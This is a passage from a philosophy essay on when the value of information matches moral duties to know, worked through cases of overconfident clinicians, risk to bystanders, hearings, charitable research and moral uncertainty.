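This is the better solution, but it changes what the theory measures. Lee-Stronach's numbers depend on who is actually less productive. In the theory Smith attacks, a manager who lays off Max in ignorance has done everything duty requires. Nothing is lost through ignorance, so Smith's conclusion about that theory is right.

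Swenson's ideal has a related weakness because it concerns only what Claire believes. She could satisfy it by laying off the person she believes is least productive, whether she got that belief from a horoscope or from the personnel records. To explain why the records are better, a theory must give weight to whether her belief is true. Such a theory can then use the value of information, with violations of duty in place of lost utility.

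### When the agent is sure and wrong

Even when the formula uses the right quantities, its result can conflict with the duty to check. In *The moral clout of reasonable beliefs*, Smith describes Brad, a physician's assistant who is treating a woman for a migraine. Of the two standard drugs, one must go into a muscle and the other must drip into a vein. Brad has mixed them up but feels sure he remembers correctly, so he doesn't read the label. The woman develops gangrene and loses her arm.

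Suppose reading the label loses 1 unit of value and a wrong injection loses 1,000,000. If Brad puts the chance of a mistake at one in ten million, reading the label is worth only 0.1 to him. By this calculation he should inject immediately, yet he clearly ought to read the label.

One reply is that Brad used the wrong probability. On Zimmerman's view, the probability should reflect the evidence available to Brad, including the fact that people who feel sure are sometimes wrong. If they are wrong once in 1,000 injections, reading the label is worth 1,000.

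Smith rejects this kind of reply. She argues that what people ought to do, in the sense meant to guide their decisions, depends on the beliefs they have, not the ones they should have had. In one of her examples, Alex, a medic on a space station, should have found out before launch which antibiotic works best in zero gravity. He didn't, so he packed B and C but not A. Ground control then tells him that A is best, but the radio link fails before he can learn whether B or C is better. When the crew fall ill, telling Alex to act on the beliefs he should have had doesn't help, because if he had investigated in time, he would have brought A and would now use it, but there is none on the station.

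She explains Brad's mistake differently. He knew that the stakes were high and that he would lose nothing by checking, so he should have checked even though he felt sure. With the numbers above, this explanation works only if he thought the chance of a mistake was at least one in a million. If his doubt was smaller than that, her view seems to imply that he had no duty to check.

She has a strong case about Alex, who can no longer investigate in time. Brad still can, but he cannot tell that he is too confident. A rule adopted in advance solves this problem. If a clinic knows that its staff are wrong once in every 1,000 times they feel sure, it can require them to read every label, and Brad can follow the rule without doubting himself. Over 1,000 injections, following the rule means a loss of 1,000 but prevents an average loss of 1,000,000. Correcting the probability therefore removes the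 mismatch, although someone other than the overconfident person may have to correct it.

### When someone else bears the risk

Jill's patient gains from a better drug and bears the risk of a wrong one. Often, though, one person saves time by not checking and someone else may get hurt. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of checking that nobody is standing behind a car before backing up to park. She derives duties to know from other moral duties, such as the duty not to harm people.

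Suppose looking is a loss of 1 unit for the driver, and there is one chance in 100,000 that someone is behind the car. An accident would be a loss of 10,000,000 units for that person and 50,000 for the driver. If drivers count only their own losses, looking is worth 0.5 units and they shouldn't look, but if they count everyone's, it is worth 100.5 units and they should.

Some people deliberately avoid information because they would feel they had to act on it. Suppose a shopper saves $20 by buying clothes from a company, thinks there is an even chance that it uses forced labor, and would stop buying the clothes after learning that it does. Finding out then has an expected cost of $10 to the shopper. *You Oughta Know* argues that choosing this kind of ignorance is immoral except in unusual cases. A value-of-information calculation that includes the workers' interests can support the same conclusion,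 because the information may lead the shopper to a better choice.

Even when everyone's interests count equally, the value of looking can still conflict with the duty to look. Suppose the delay from looking harms a delivery company's customers by 150 in total at each stop. That is more than the 100.5 that looking is worth, so by this calculation the driver shouldn't look. But the customers get the benefit while a bystander bears most of the risk, and many people would say that the driver must still look. The company could give harm to bystanders twice as much weight, which would make looking worth 200.5. The formula works with any such weight but doesn't determine what it should be.

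Giving the duty not to harm others absolute priority doesn't solve this. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories with such priorities are in danger of becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when it is uncertain whether the overriding reason applies. If no amount of saved time can justify any added risk, the driver can never stop looking, because another glance might always reveal someone. If the duty applies only when the risk is above one in a million, a company could skip the check at a million stops that each fall just below the limit, even though it would probably injure someone. Correcting the agent's values removes the mismatch that comes from selfishness, but whether risks and benefits are distributed fairly is a separate moral question.

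### When no answer would change the verdict

Suppose a camera has recorded an employee taking money from the till. The manager is certain of the facts, the penalty is fixed, and nothing the employee could say would change the decision. A hearing would have no value as information, but many people would still say the employee should get one.

Sometimes the manager is too certain. The employee might explain that the owner had asked her to move the money, which hadn't occurred to the manager. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such an explanation, and dismissing an innocent person is as bad as wasting 1,000 hours of the manager's time. A hearing that would bring out the explanation is then worth ten hours of the manager's time. A hearing can also be valuable because what the employee says might affect the penalty.

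But suppose none of this applies. The manager already has a recording of everything the employee would say at a hearing, and it doesn't change the verdict. If the employee still has a claim to speak for herself and get an answer, that claim can't rest on what the manager would learn. Consent works similarly. A surgeon who has known a patient for years may be certain that the patient would agree to an operation, but must still ask her.

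Someone who wants to keep the calculation can assign a value to the hearing itself, perhaps 5 for treating the employee with respect. This can give the right total, but the 5 isn't value of information, because the manager gets it even without learning anything. It may not explain the duty either. Kiesewetter notes that Kantians typically think an act of the required kind is valuable because it is right, not the other way around. For them, the 5 would only describe a duty they had already established on other grounds.

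A skeptic could answer that a hearing with a fixed result is a sham, and that employers owe their staff a procedure in which a good answer can change the verdict. Such a procedure has value as information because it will catch some mistakes over many cases. This is the best defense of the value-of-information calculation, and it may explain why organizations should hold hearings even when managers feel certain. It doesn't explain why this particular employee could complain if the manager skipped her hearing. More accurate probabilities would remove only the cases of false certainty, so at least some duties to ask or listen don't come from the value of information.

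### When information is valuable but nobody has to seek it

Information can also be worth gathering when there is no duty to gather it. Smith describes a voter, Daria, who can learn about three candidates for governor from a radio program, a televised debate or a newspaper editorial. Each source would convince her that a different candidate was best. Smith supposes that her duty to inform herself is modest and that one source is enough. A second source could change Daria's vote and might well be worth an hour of her time, but she would do nothing wrong by spending the evening on something more entertaining.

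Part of the explanation is that people have far more worthwhile questions than time to answer them. *The Obligation to Know* (Vanderheiden 2016) argues that nobody can reasonably be expected to respond to every call for help, though nobody may refuse to listen to any of them. This leaves a limited duty to find out about one's own part in harmful social practices. When calculating the value of an hour's research, an agent should subtract the value of whatever else it could have achieved in that hour. An agent in the repeated tiger problem should likewise listen less, because it could use the time to start another profitable round. Smith similarly says that someone should rescue a toddler from a flooded storm drain before correcting their own inconsistent beliefs about who is president of Armenia.

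This reply fails when research would be the best use of the agent's time. Suppose a donor is about to give $1,000 to a decent charity. An evening's research would lead her to one that does three times as much good, and nothing else she could do that evening would help anyone as much. Many people would admire her for doing the research but wouldn't say that she had to. A strict consequentialist would say that she did have to, and that the common judgment is wrong.

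Another response is to measure only what duty requires. Kiesewetter explains how Zimmerman's framework handles theories on which people must bring about a certain level of well-being but needn't go beyond it. On such a theory, duty depends only on whether they reach that level. If a $1,000 gift to either charity is enough, the donor's research has no value by this measure, and the mismatch disappears. But the theory must specify where duty ends before anyone can calculate the research's value. Changing the values here therefore means choosing a moral theory, unlike changing Brad's probability, which corrects a mistake.

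### What is it worth to answer a moral question?

So far the agents have been unsure about facts, such as which drug is the cure. People can also be unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord apply the value of information to this kind of doubt. The possible states are now moral theories. The agent gives each one a probability, and the theories' ratings of the options replace utilities in the usual formula.

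Suppose a foundation can spend its budget on malaria nets or on better conditions for farm animals, and is unsure how much animals matter.

| Moral theory | Probability | Nets | Farm animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals matter little | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| Animals matter a great deal | 30% | 10 | 50 |

The nets are worth 10 on either theory, and helping animals is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 50 = 15.7 on average, so without more information the foundation should help animals. If it could learn which theory was true, it would expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22, so the answer is worth 6.3. If the good it does is proportional to what it spends, it could spend up to 29% of its budget on finding out.

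Real moral inquiry is rarely so conclusive. Suppose a year of study is equally likely to leave the foundation 10% or 50% confident that animals matter a great deal. It would choose the nets in the first case and the animals in the second, for an expected value of 17.75. The study adds 2.05, so it is worth up to about 12% of the budget.

The calculation requires the ratings from all the theories to be on a common scale. Doubling every rating in the second row would make helping animals worth 30.7 and leave the answer worth 6.3. Halving them would make helping animals worth 8.2 and the nets 8.5, so the foundation would choose the nets, and the answer would be worth 6. Some theories may only specify which acts are permissible, and there is no agreement on how to put such theories on a scale at all.

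Moral inquiry can also be worth nothing. Smith supposes that Jill is 99.98% sure of the Objective View, under which she ought to give whichever drug is actually the cure. She should still give drug B, because she doesn't know which of the other two drugs is the cure. Settling the debate about obligation wouldn't change what she gives her patient, but a perfect test of the drugs would.
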